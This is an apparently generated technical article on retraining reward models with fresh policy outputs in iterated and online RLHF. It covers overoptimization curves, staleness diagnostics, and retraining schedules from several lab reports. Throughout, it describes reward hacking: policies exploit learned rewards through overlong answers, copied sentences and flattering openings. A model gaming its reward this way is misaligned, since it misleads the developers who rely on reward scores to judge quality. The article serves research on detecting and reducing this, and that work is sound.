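# Retraining Reward Models on Fresh Policy Outputs: Iterated and Online RLHF

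## What the retraining loop is and what it is meant to fix

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another kind of agent, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which output people will choose. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two.

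The reward model usually learns from human comparisons of text that the language model wrote before RLHF began, but RLHF changes what the language model writes. Eventually the reward model has to score text unlike anything people compared, and its scores stop reflecting what people want. Iterated and online RLHF both try to fix this by collecting new comparisons of the language model's current outputs, retraining the reward model on them, and training the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the practice as widespread in industry and its effect as uncertain. It might solve the problem, delay it, or replace one form of it with another.

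### From comparisons to scores

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible output y, and an output drawn from these probabilities is called a policy sample. Training usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which developers have already trained on good example answers. A labeller reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label.

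Labels are noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put the usual rate of agreement between labellers at 60–75%, where coin-flipping would give 50%. The standard approach therefore treats each label as a chance event whose odds depend on a hidden score r for each output. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

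Suppose output A has a score of 2.0 and output B a score of 0.5. The model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(2.0 − 0.5))) ≈ 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary.

A reward model is a neural network that supplies these scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build one, which is to take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole network to make the labels as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. In the example above, a label in favour of A has a penalty of 0.20. A label in favour of B has a penalty of 1.70, and training on it pushes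 the two scores closer together.

The policy then trains to raise its score, but not at any price. The quantity it maximizes, averaged over prompts, is

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score of the policy's own outputs. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy has moved from a reference model π₀, usually the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's outputs. If the policy gives an answer probability 0.02 and the starting model gave it 0.005, the log ratio for that answer is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. The weight λ sets the penalty per nat.

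The penalty can be very small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set λ to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.1-point advantage raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to only 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

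### Why the score stops tracking quality

A reward model learns from outputs that people labelled, and it has to extrapolate when it scores outputs unlike them. Policy training raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, which moves the policy away from the starting model and toward outputs whose scores are extrapolated. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that extrapolation is least accurate at the top of the scale, because the starting model's outputs mostly deserve low scores and so the labels provide little information about excellent ones. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this in their reward models, which became less accurate when both outputs in a pair had high scores, though they note that such pairs are also harder to tell apart.

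In one of Bai and colleagues' test cases, the reward models guessed badly. A person asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other is fluent but wrongly says there are 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the wrong answer far higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer by hand, and Bai and colleagues suspect the models misjudged it because their training data came entirely from language models.

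When the reward model scores a pattern too highly, training makes that pattern more common in the policy's outputs, so the policy does not depend on chance to find such cases. A pattern that raises the score without improving the output is called an exploit.

The proxy reward is the reward model's score. The gold reward is the judgement that score stands in for, made by people or, in simulations, by a much larger model in their place. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between an output's proxy and gold rewards. Overoptimization is continuing to train after the gold reward starts to fall, while the proxy reward still rises. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, thinks it is unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model.

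The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and optimized policies against those proxies. As the policies moved away from the starting model, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The gold reward fell less with larger proxies and more labels.

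Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise, which new data on the policy's outputs should do little to reduce. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random error, and the gold reward and the error have equal variance, then choosing high-scoring outputs selects for errors that raise the score as much as for quality. Only half of each gain in proxy score is then a gain in gold reward. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy's outputs drifting away from the reward model's training data, and retraining is meant to fix this drift.

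Their fitted curve makes the distinction precise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward after reinforcement learning is then

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Now cover the same distance in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each. Every step contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k steps add up to

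d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining does not remove the loss from noise, which is part of α. The gain from retraining is βd·log k, so each doubling of the number of steps, k, adds about 0.69βd. This result is calculated, not measured in an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from step to step. Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to break down once the steps became short enough.

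One option that takes less work than retraining, and can be tried first, is a heavier KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues, using a single reward model and deliberately noisy labels, had to raise the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this made the policy significantly worse.

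Another option is to buy more labels at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and increased the number of labels M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward that optimization could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. They labeled only outputs of one fixed model and left gathering labels adaptively, as a policy changes, to future work.

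### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Gao and colleagues illustrate the same failure with answer length. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people's true scores are 0 for a 100-word answer, 1 for 200 words, 0.9 for 320 words and −1 for 600 words. The people training the models don't know this.

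The starting model writes answers of 100 to 200 words. Labellers compare 1,000 pairs, each with one answer of 100 words and one of 200, and choose the longer answer 731 times. That rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1 point, so the reward model fits a straight line that adds one point for every 100 words and matches its training data exactly.

Policy training moves up the line to longer outputs until it reaches the 600-word limit, where the proxy reward is 5 and the gold reward is −1. A KL penalty as light as the one in Bai and colleagues' runs would subtract 0.1 from the proxy reward. The reward model implies that people would choose a 600-word answer over a 200-word one 98% of the time, but the true figure is 12%.

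Labellers next compare 1,000 pairs of 600-word and 200-word answers, and choose the longer one only 119 times. Under the formula, a 600-word answer therefore scores −1, which is 2 points below a 200-word answer. No straight line fits both sets of labels, but a curve through the scores at all three lengths does, and it peaks near 320 words.

| Answer length | Gold reward | Proxy reward, first labels only | Proxy reward, both sets of labels |
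|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 320 words | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 600 words | −1 | 5 | −1 |

When the policy trains again, it settles at about 320 words, with a proxy reward of 1.4 and a gold reward of 0.9. The gap has shrunk from 6 points to 0.5, but some remains because nobody has labelled a 320-word answer yet. The policy is still slightly worse than one that always wrote 200 words. In another round of labelling, people would choose the 320-word answer over the 200-word one 48% of the time, where the reward model predicts 60%, and retraining on those labels would flatten the curve a little more.

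### The steps of the loop

Written out in general, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample: the current policy writes two or more outputs for each of a set of prompts. The first time through, the current policy is the starting model.
2. Label: people, or a model standing in for them, mark the better output for each prompt.
3. Combine data: the new labels join the old ones, replace them, or mix with a selection of them.
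4. Retrain: the reward model learns from the combined labels.
5. Re-optimize: the policy trains against the new reward model, beginning either from the starting model or from where it last stopped.
6. Check: labellers compare the new policy's outputs with those of an earlier model, to see whether the gold reward rose along with the proxy. Then the procedure returns to step 1.

One pass through these steps is a round. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in a simulation. In each round, they generated two outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, labeled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Fresh samples are outputs of the current policy. A reward model is stale when its training data no longer resemble the current policy's outputs, and a refresh updates it on fresh samples.

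Offline RLHF collects all its labels before policy training. Iterated RLHF collects labels in several rounds and retrains the reward model in each. Online RLHF collects labels during training and updates the reward model and the policy after every small batch.

The literature uses "iterated" and "online" loosely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies "online" to any scheme that can gather more labels adaptively, and *RLHF Deciphered* treats the two words as synonyms. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves "iterative" for updates on large batches, as opposed to updates after every pair. Bai and colleagues called their rounds "iterated online RLHF" and acknowledged that their use of "online" was unconventional.

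Fresh labels can only move the reward model towards what labellers reward, which may differ from what the developers had in mind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, collecting new labels throughout training. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied text, which is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. Retraining on more of these labels would not have removed the copying.

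### Where the loop came from

The loop is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Policy training, labelling and reward fitting all ran at the same time, and they reported that feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues then compared online with offline collection for language models, using 60,000 labels for each. Labellers preferred the online model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles, but the two methods performed equally well on simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. The fully online system was hard to debug, and Ziegler and colleagues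 recommended working in batches instead. Bai and colleagues worked in batches for about five weeks, updating their models roughly weekly, giving each new policy to labellers, and collecting 22,000 comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 with showing that repeated rounds significantly improve a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two main challenges with preference data, the need for labels on outputs from the model being trained and the cost and complexity of collecting them.

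## Checking whether the reward model is out of date

Retraining requires new labels, so developers want to know whether a reward model is out of date before they pay for them. The cheapest checks use numbers that policy training already produces. These can show that the policy's outputs have changed, but training is meant to change them, so this doesn't show that the reward model now scores them wrongly. To find that out, developers have to check the new outputs with another reward model, labellers or an outside test, all of which cost more.

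### Distance from the labelled data

Training with a KL penalty already computes the KL divergence, so checking it takes almost no extra compute. But the penalty usually measures distance from the starting model. After the first round, some of the labelled outputs come from a later policy, so developers also need to keep a copy of that policy and measure the distance from it.

The KL value that should cause concern depends on the optimization method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same amount of optimization, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. KL is more useful within one method. In their runs, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold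 reward at almost the same KL. A team that knows the KL at which quality peaked in its last run therefore has a rough warning level for the next, as long as the method and the reward model are similar.

KL also doesn't show what has changed. Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its answers with a compliment, and the policy learns to open all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the KL is log(1/0.05), about 3 nats, which would be easy to overlook in runs like Anthropic's, where KL could approach 100. If the reward model overrates compliments, every answer now has an inflated score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) makes the same point about a flattering tone, and adds that severe overoptimization routinely happens under strict KL limits. Plotting the score next to the KL doesn't help, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), because both curves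 can look healthy while quality falls.

### Jumps in the scores

Developers can also compare the reward model's scores for the policy's current outputs with its scores for the labelled ones. When Bai and colleagues did this, scores on ordinary requests for help stayed within the usual range of the labelled data, but scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies had moved into the upper tail, where there were few labelled examples. Policies from that stage gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Averaging the scores over both kinds of prompt could have hidden the problem.

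Successful training also produces high scores, so a sudden change is more informative than a high level. Bai and colleagues found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL for much of training, and they hoped this regularity would help detect unexpected behaviour. When the score jumps above this trend, somebody should read the outputs responsible. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise recommends tracking outputs with unusually high rewards and weak support from independent checks.

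Two other methods need no labels but take more work. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, in which developers alter the formatting of the policy's outputs, separately damage their meaning, and compare the effects on the score. If formatting affects the score more than meaning does, recent gains in score are suspect. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes comparing the reward model's internal representations of outputs from the policy and the starting model. The measure is the share of policy outputs that lie improbably far from the starting model's outputs, given how widely those normally vary. However, an output can be unusual because it is better, and the measure doesn't separate such outputs from the rest.

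### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained on different labels or from different random seeds tend to agree on outputs like their training data and disagree on outputs unlike it. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so developers have to align the zero points before comparing scores. Bai and colleagues did this by subtracting each model's mean score on a fixed set of held-out outputs.

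Their 2022 diagnostic uses a second reward model as a kind of test set. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored the same outputs with the second, whose labels had not been used in that training. The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first reward model's average score was higher than the second's, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. They repeated the test with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

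Bai and colleagues called these experiments inconclusive because both reward models might make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that the diagnostic may therefore understate the problem, since both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data. To test the effect of pretraining, they pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and turned each copy into five reward models, for 25 in total at each of three sizes. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its choice significantly lower than those from the same run did, because shared pretraining had made the related models overrate the same outputs.

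Even unrelated reward models can share an error if it comes from the labels. In the previous section's answer-length example, the labellers compared only answers of 100 and 200 words. Two reward models each trained on 500 of those pairs would fit nearly the same straight line. Both would score a 600-word answer about 6 points too high, and their scores would usually differ by less than a point.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results also show why a good score on old test data is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize. Their 25 models with 770 million parameters had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons of chatbot replies, averaging 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time. On a summarization task, the reward models'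 rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further as RLHF went on, especially when the KL penalty was light.

Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal loss on held-out data to be equally robust, whatever their size and number of labels, and found weak evidence for this. The relationship may hold roughly on average for models built the same way, but it is a poor guarantee, because a test on old pairs measures average error on typical outputs, while policy training pushes the policy toward the outputs with the largest errors.

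### Comparing whole distributions of scores

In a simulation, a gold reward model can score every output, so researchers usually measure staleness as the difference between the average proxy score and the average gold score. Wolf and colleagues point out that averages can miss errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence policy training the most.

Suppose a proxy reward model scores 900 outputs correctly and another 100 outputs 5 points too high, so its average score is 0.5 points too high. A second proxy that scores all 1,000 outputs 0.5 points too high has the same average error, but this error is harmless because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the outputs compare. Training against the first proxy would push the policy towards the 100 overrated outputs.

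Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the full sets of scores. They first standardize each set, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that reward models that differ only in zero point and scale count as identical. Then they compute the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions. For proxy scores a and gold scores b, its square is

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

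where a′ and b′ are other scores from the same sets. The function k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score is typically as close to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the result is about zero. A bulge of inflated scores in the upper tail makes it positive.

They took this measurement on 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 training steps. Each round trained the policy again from the same starting model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank at first, as the policy began to write text much like the labelled outputs, and then grew again as the policy moved beyond them. This happened in all four rounds, most sharply in the first, but the averages alone did not show it.

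The measure ignores which output received which score, so a proxy that ranked every output backwards could pass if the scores were spread symmetrically. The squared distance is also roughly proportional to the square of the share of outputs affected, so an exploit in 1% of outputs barely changes it. The measure also needs a gold reward model. Outside a simulation, a larger model would have to judge the outputs instead, and the measure would miss any errors that judge shared with the proxy.

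### Accuracy on freshly labelled pairs

The most direct test is to have people compare outputs from the current policy and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the one they chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model matched labellers on 72% of held-out pairs from the starting model. Developers then buy labels for 300 fresh pairs, each on a different prompt drawn at random, and the reward model matches 186 of them, or 62%. The standard error is

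√(0.62 × 0.38 / 300) ≈ 0.028

and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way, or 56.5% to 67.5%. The old figure of 72% lies well outside it, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. The size of the fall remains uncertain, at anywhere from about 4 to 16 points. A fall from 72% to 69% would have been too small to detect with 300 labels. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 1,000.

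The fall is real, but it doesn't yet show that the reward model is out of date, because fresh pairs may be harder to judge. As a policy improves, the two outputs in a pair can become more alike in quality, and people agree less about which is better. Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on labelled pairs from their initial models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies, yet its accuracy on held-out pairs still fell from 74% for the initial models to 70% for best-of-n sampling and 67% for the RLHF policies.

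Calibration helps to separate the two explanations without further labels. A reward model is calibrated if people choose its higher-scoring output as often as the scores imply. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring output, and the average of these probabilities is the implied accuracy. If the fresh pairs are merely closer in quality, a calibrated reward model will give them smaller score differences, and the implied accuracy will fall too. If the implied accuracy over the 300 pairs is 63%, the measured 62% is about what the scores predicted, and new labels may not help much. If the implied accuracy is 75%, the reward model should have matched people's choices on 225 pairs instead of 186, so its scores are misleading on the current outputs, which would justify a refresh.

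Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only for helpfulness were very well calibrated on data like the models' training data. Models also trained for harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring output a little more often than the scores implied. The drop in accuracy on high-scoring pairs grew as they raised the score cutoff, which they attributed partly to the two outputs in such pairs having similar scores. They expected diminishing returns from further policy training at high scores, and gave this as a reason to collect new labels on outputs from improved policies.

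Some of the fresh pairs should also compare a current output with one from an earlier policy. If a policy writes only 600-word answers and both outputs in each pair come from it, the labels will contain no information about whether 600 words is too long. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare policies from different stages of training, the reward model significantly overestimated how strongly people preferred the later ones.

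Much of that error came from a mismatch in the prompts. The predictions were based on single replies to conversations that other models had written, but the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, the predictions moved considerably closer to people's choices, though a gap remained. Developers who don't score the conversations that people judged may mistake a change in the prompts for a failure of the reward model.

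A good result on fresh pairs applies only to the policy that wrote them, which further training will change. Because the test measures agreement with labellers, it also cannot reveal a habit that labellers reward by mistake, such as the copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries.

### An outside benchmark

A benchmark not used in training can catch errors that the reward model and its labellers share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) treats a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward as the sign of reward hacking, and reports this pattern in both clinical counselling and story writing. Benchmarks are often easy to run, but it is hard to build one that measures what developers care about, especially for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

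A benchmark score can fall even if the reward model is not out of date. Bai and colleagues' smaller models did worse on many standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after RLHF, while their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on most of them. A small model may lose one skill as it gains another, and new preference labels might not restore the lost skill. If a model judges the benchmark, its errors also affect the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model, but worried that it would make the same errors as the smaller ones because all of them were trained on the same data. They added a second judge that was not trained on that data.

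The benchmark score also falls only after quality has dropped. Running the benchmark on saved versions of the policy throughout training shows roughly when its score and the reward model's score began to diverge, and which version to go back to.

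## Choosing how often to retrain

New labels take time to collect, so developers usually plan reward model refreshes before training begins instead of waiting for a check to fail. Longer intervals let the policy drift further from the labelled outputs, while shorter ones require more waiting for labels, more reward model training, or both.

Each extra refresh also helps less than the one before. In the calculation from Gao and colleagues' curve, every doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount to the gold reward. Going from 4 reward models to 16 therefore gains as much as going from 1 to 4, but requires 12 more models instead of 3.

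### Three schedules in one experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compared offline, periodic and online schedules at Google DeepMind. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. A reward model trained on human choices and based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the labellers. It scored both outputs in a pair, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew the choice at random with that probability. This made the simulated labels noisy, as human labels are.

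The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. Each prompt appeared once, in a batch of 64. To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues compared each policy with the starting model on 1,000 separate prompts. They averaged the simulator's preference probabilities to get a win rate, where 50% means no improvement.

In the offline arm, the starting model wrote all the outputs to be labelled. Asghari and colleagues trained one reward model on the labels and then trained the policy against it. They saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on another 1,000 prompts. A full run has about 20 saved versions, so choosing among them with real labellers would take about 20,000 extra comparisons.

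In the periodic arm, they retrained after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Each time, they trained a new reward model on all the labels so far, then trained a new policy from the starting model. That policy generated the outputs for the next 400 batches.

The online arm updates both models incrementally instead of retraining them from scratch. After each batch of 64 choices, the reward model gets a small update, then the policy does, and the updated policy generates the next outputs for labelling.

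The workloads differ widely. The table gives them for 2,800 batches (seven full periods, or 179,200 choices). They are calculated from the design of each arm, assuming 64 prompts per batch and excluding the evaluations.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for labels | 1 | 7 | 2,800 |
| Reward model updates | 2,800 | 11,200 | 2,800 |
| Policy updates | 2,800 | 11,200 | 5,600 |
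| Outputs generated | 0.7 million | 1.8 million | 5.7 million |
| Most policy updates against one reward model | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2 |

The periodic arm does four times as much reward model training as the other two because it trains every new reward model on all the old labels again. Halving the period to 200 batches would raise the total from 11,200 updates to 21,000, and retraining from scratch after every batch would take 3.9 million. Theorists can ignore this extra training, and the online procedure in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, refits the reward model to all the labels at every step. Asghari and colleagues avoid it by adjusting the models they already have. Their online arm still generates the most text because the policy writes 16 outputs for every prompt, but online training in general doesn't require this.

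The last row of the table overstates the drift in the periodic arm. The seventh policy in that arm is trained for 2,800 updates against one reward model, but that reward model has already learned from outputs of the starting model and six later policies, so only what lies beyond the sixth policy is new to it. In the offline arm, the policy's whole path is new to the reward model.

Asghari and colleagues found that the schedules with fresh samples did much better than the offline one for the same number of choices. They add that more frequent retraining helps more, until it takes too much compute. The paper's main result, a more than tenfold reduction in the labels needed, came from a fourth arm that also picked the most informative pairs to label, so the schedule alone doesn't explain it. The simulator also returns choices instantly, which removes the main practical obstacle to online training.

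### The online update, step by step

In each cycle of the online arm, the policy generates 16 outputs for each of 64 prompts, and the simulator chooses between two randomly picked outputs per prompt.

The reward model learns from that choice. Call the chosen output Y and the other one Y′, and let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the simulator made. The update follows the gradient of log p, which works out as

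(1 − p) × (∇r(Y) − ∇r(Y′))

where ∇r is the direction in which the reward model's parameters must move to raise a score. The update raises the score of Y and lowers that of Y′, and its size depends on how surprising the choice was. If the reward model already gave Y a 90% chance, the factor in front is 0.1. If it gave Y a 20% chance, the factor is 0.8. Asghari and colleagues add up these gradients over the batch and cap the total before applying it.

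Next, the updated reward model scores the outputs and the policy learns from the scores. The policy never learns from the label directly. For an output Y compared with Y′, the reinforcement signal is

p(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive constant. A positive signal raises the probability of Y, and a negative one lowers it. Every pair enters twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance, then without ε the signal is +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′.

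This signal limits how strongly an exploit can influence the policy. In the toy example with answer lengths, the first reward model scored a 600-word answer 4 points above a 200-word one, which gives a signal of 0.48. A 40-point gap would give at most 0.5.

For each of the 64 prompts, the policy learns from the labelled pair and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 outputs. It then makes a second update on 64 new, unlabelled prompts, again writing 16 outputs for each, and learns from the highest and lowest scorers and from the second highest and second lowest.

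A penalty also holds the policy close to an "anchor", which is a moving average of its own past parameters. After each update,

new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × current policy

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.99, for example, the anchor would mostly reflect the last few hundred updates. The penalty is the KL divergence between the anchor and the policy, added up over the tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) and multiplied by a weight β, which is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve.

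A penalty on distance from the fixed starting model limits how far the policy can move in total, while a penalty on distance from a moving anchor mainly limits how fast it moves. A moving anchor suits online training because the reward model keeps getting labels on the current policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea to training in rounds. After each reward model refresh, the method measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, because the new reward model is most accurate near that policy.

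### Sudden collapse in online training

With earlier online methods, the win rate rose for some number of batches and then fell sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Before adding ε, they tried two ways to avoid this.

One alternative to ε was to go back to a version of the policy saved before the collapse. The policy then gains nothing from labels collected after that point, and someone has to keep measuring the win rate to know which version to keep. The other was to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. That delays the collapse, but the policy also learns less from each label. Both left the policy worse than using ε did, and with ε the collapse didn't happen at the normal learning rate.

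Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small constant works. The reason may be how they sample, though no experiment in the paper tests this. In textbook policy-gradient training, a policy samples from its full range of outputs, and a constant reward for everything it writes cancels out on average. Asghari and colleagues instead sample each token from only the five most likely ones, so rewarding everything the policy writes moves probability towards those five and away from all the others. Without ε, the two signals for a pair add up to zero and don't stop probability from leaking into tokens that the policy never samples. The anchor resists this leak, but the anchor itself moves.

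A stale reward model probably did not cause the collapse. The reward model got new labels after every batch, and changing only the policy's update was enough to prevent the collapse. More frequent refreshes therefore don't protect against it. Other teams would have to find their own settings, because Asghari and colleagues give no values for ε, η or β and say they didn't aim to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

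### How developers have scheduled their rounds

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected labels in 14 weekly batches, totalling more than 1.4 million comparisons. Over the same period, it trained five successive versions of the RLHF policy. Before training each new version, it collected labels on outputs from the latest ones, because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new distribution. The labellers also saw outputs from the previous version, so each batch also tested whether the new model was better.

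At Llama 2's scale, human labeling was the bottleneck. One iteration of reinforcement learning on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Labels arrived in weekly batches, which left time for a full run between batches.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. After every round, Meta gave labellers several models and sampled the two outputs in each pair from different ones. It also made the prompts harder as the models improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but trained the policy only on the latest batches, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a reward model.

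The fullest account of more recent practice also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. The researchers trained four reward models on labels up to late September, mid-October, mid-November and late December 2024, and tested each model on each batch of labels. The table shows how often each one picked the same reply as the annotators, who were judging replies to existing conversations.

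| Reward model's labels run to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model less than a month old had lost most of its advantage over random guessing. When annotators instead chatted with the characters live and judged each reply, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3% on the next. Retraining restored accuracy each time, and accuracy on the older batches held up. Nie and colleagues attribute this to annotation guidelines that barely changed between batches, so new labels didn't contradict old ones.

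The September model did about as badly on the October batch as on the December one. If it had degraded gradually, it should have done worse on the December batch. The drop may have come within the first few weeks, in which case monthly retraining is too slow to catch it. But the annotators' questions also changed as new features arrived, and some of the replies came from rewriting prompts instead of from a policy. The table can't separate these effects from drift.

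Of the 15 versions, version 12 went wrong because it was trained too far against its reward model. The reward model trained on user conversations preferred its replies to the old model's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. The reward model's win rate on conversations from internal testers was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then set a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. Nie and colleagues had also changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data to reduce emojis, so the cap may not be the only reason for the improvement.

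Fresh prompts mattered as well as fresh outputs. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting version, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older models. Training on the newer prompts raised the two engagement measures by 10.6% and 1.6% relative to the older ones.

Other reports give less guidance on scheduling. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling outputs from the company's current best models and having its latest reward models suggest a ranking before labellers judge them. This implies that the reward models are retrained repeatedly, but not how often. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, describes alternating offline and online preference training to limit exploitation of the reward model, which concerns how the policy is trained more than when new labels are collected.

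The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the need for labels on the current model's outputs "not well documented" and cites the early Claude and Llama 2 reports as support. Those reports show that repeated rounds coincided with better models, but they don't compare different intervals between rounds. The textbook also notes that "on-policy" preference data often means outputs from the current family of models, so a team that claims to use fresh labels may be using labels for outputs from a model one or two versions old.

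### Picking an interval

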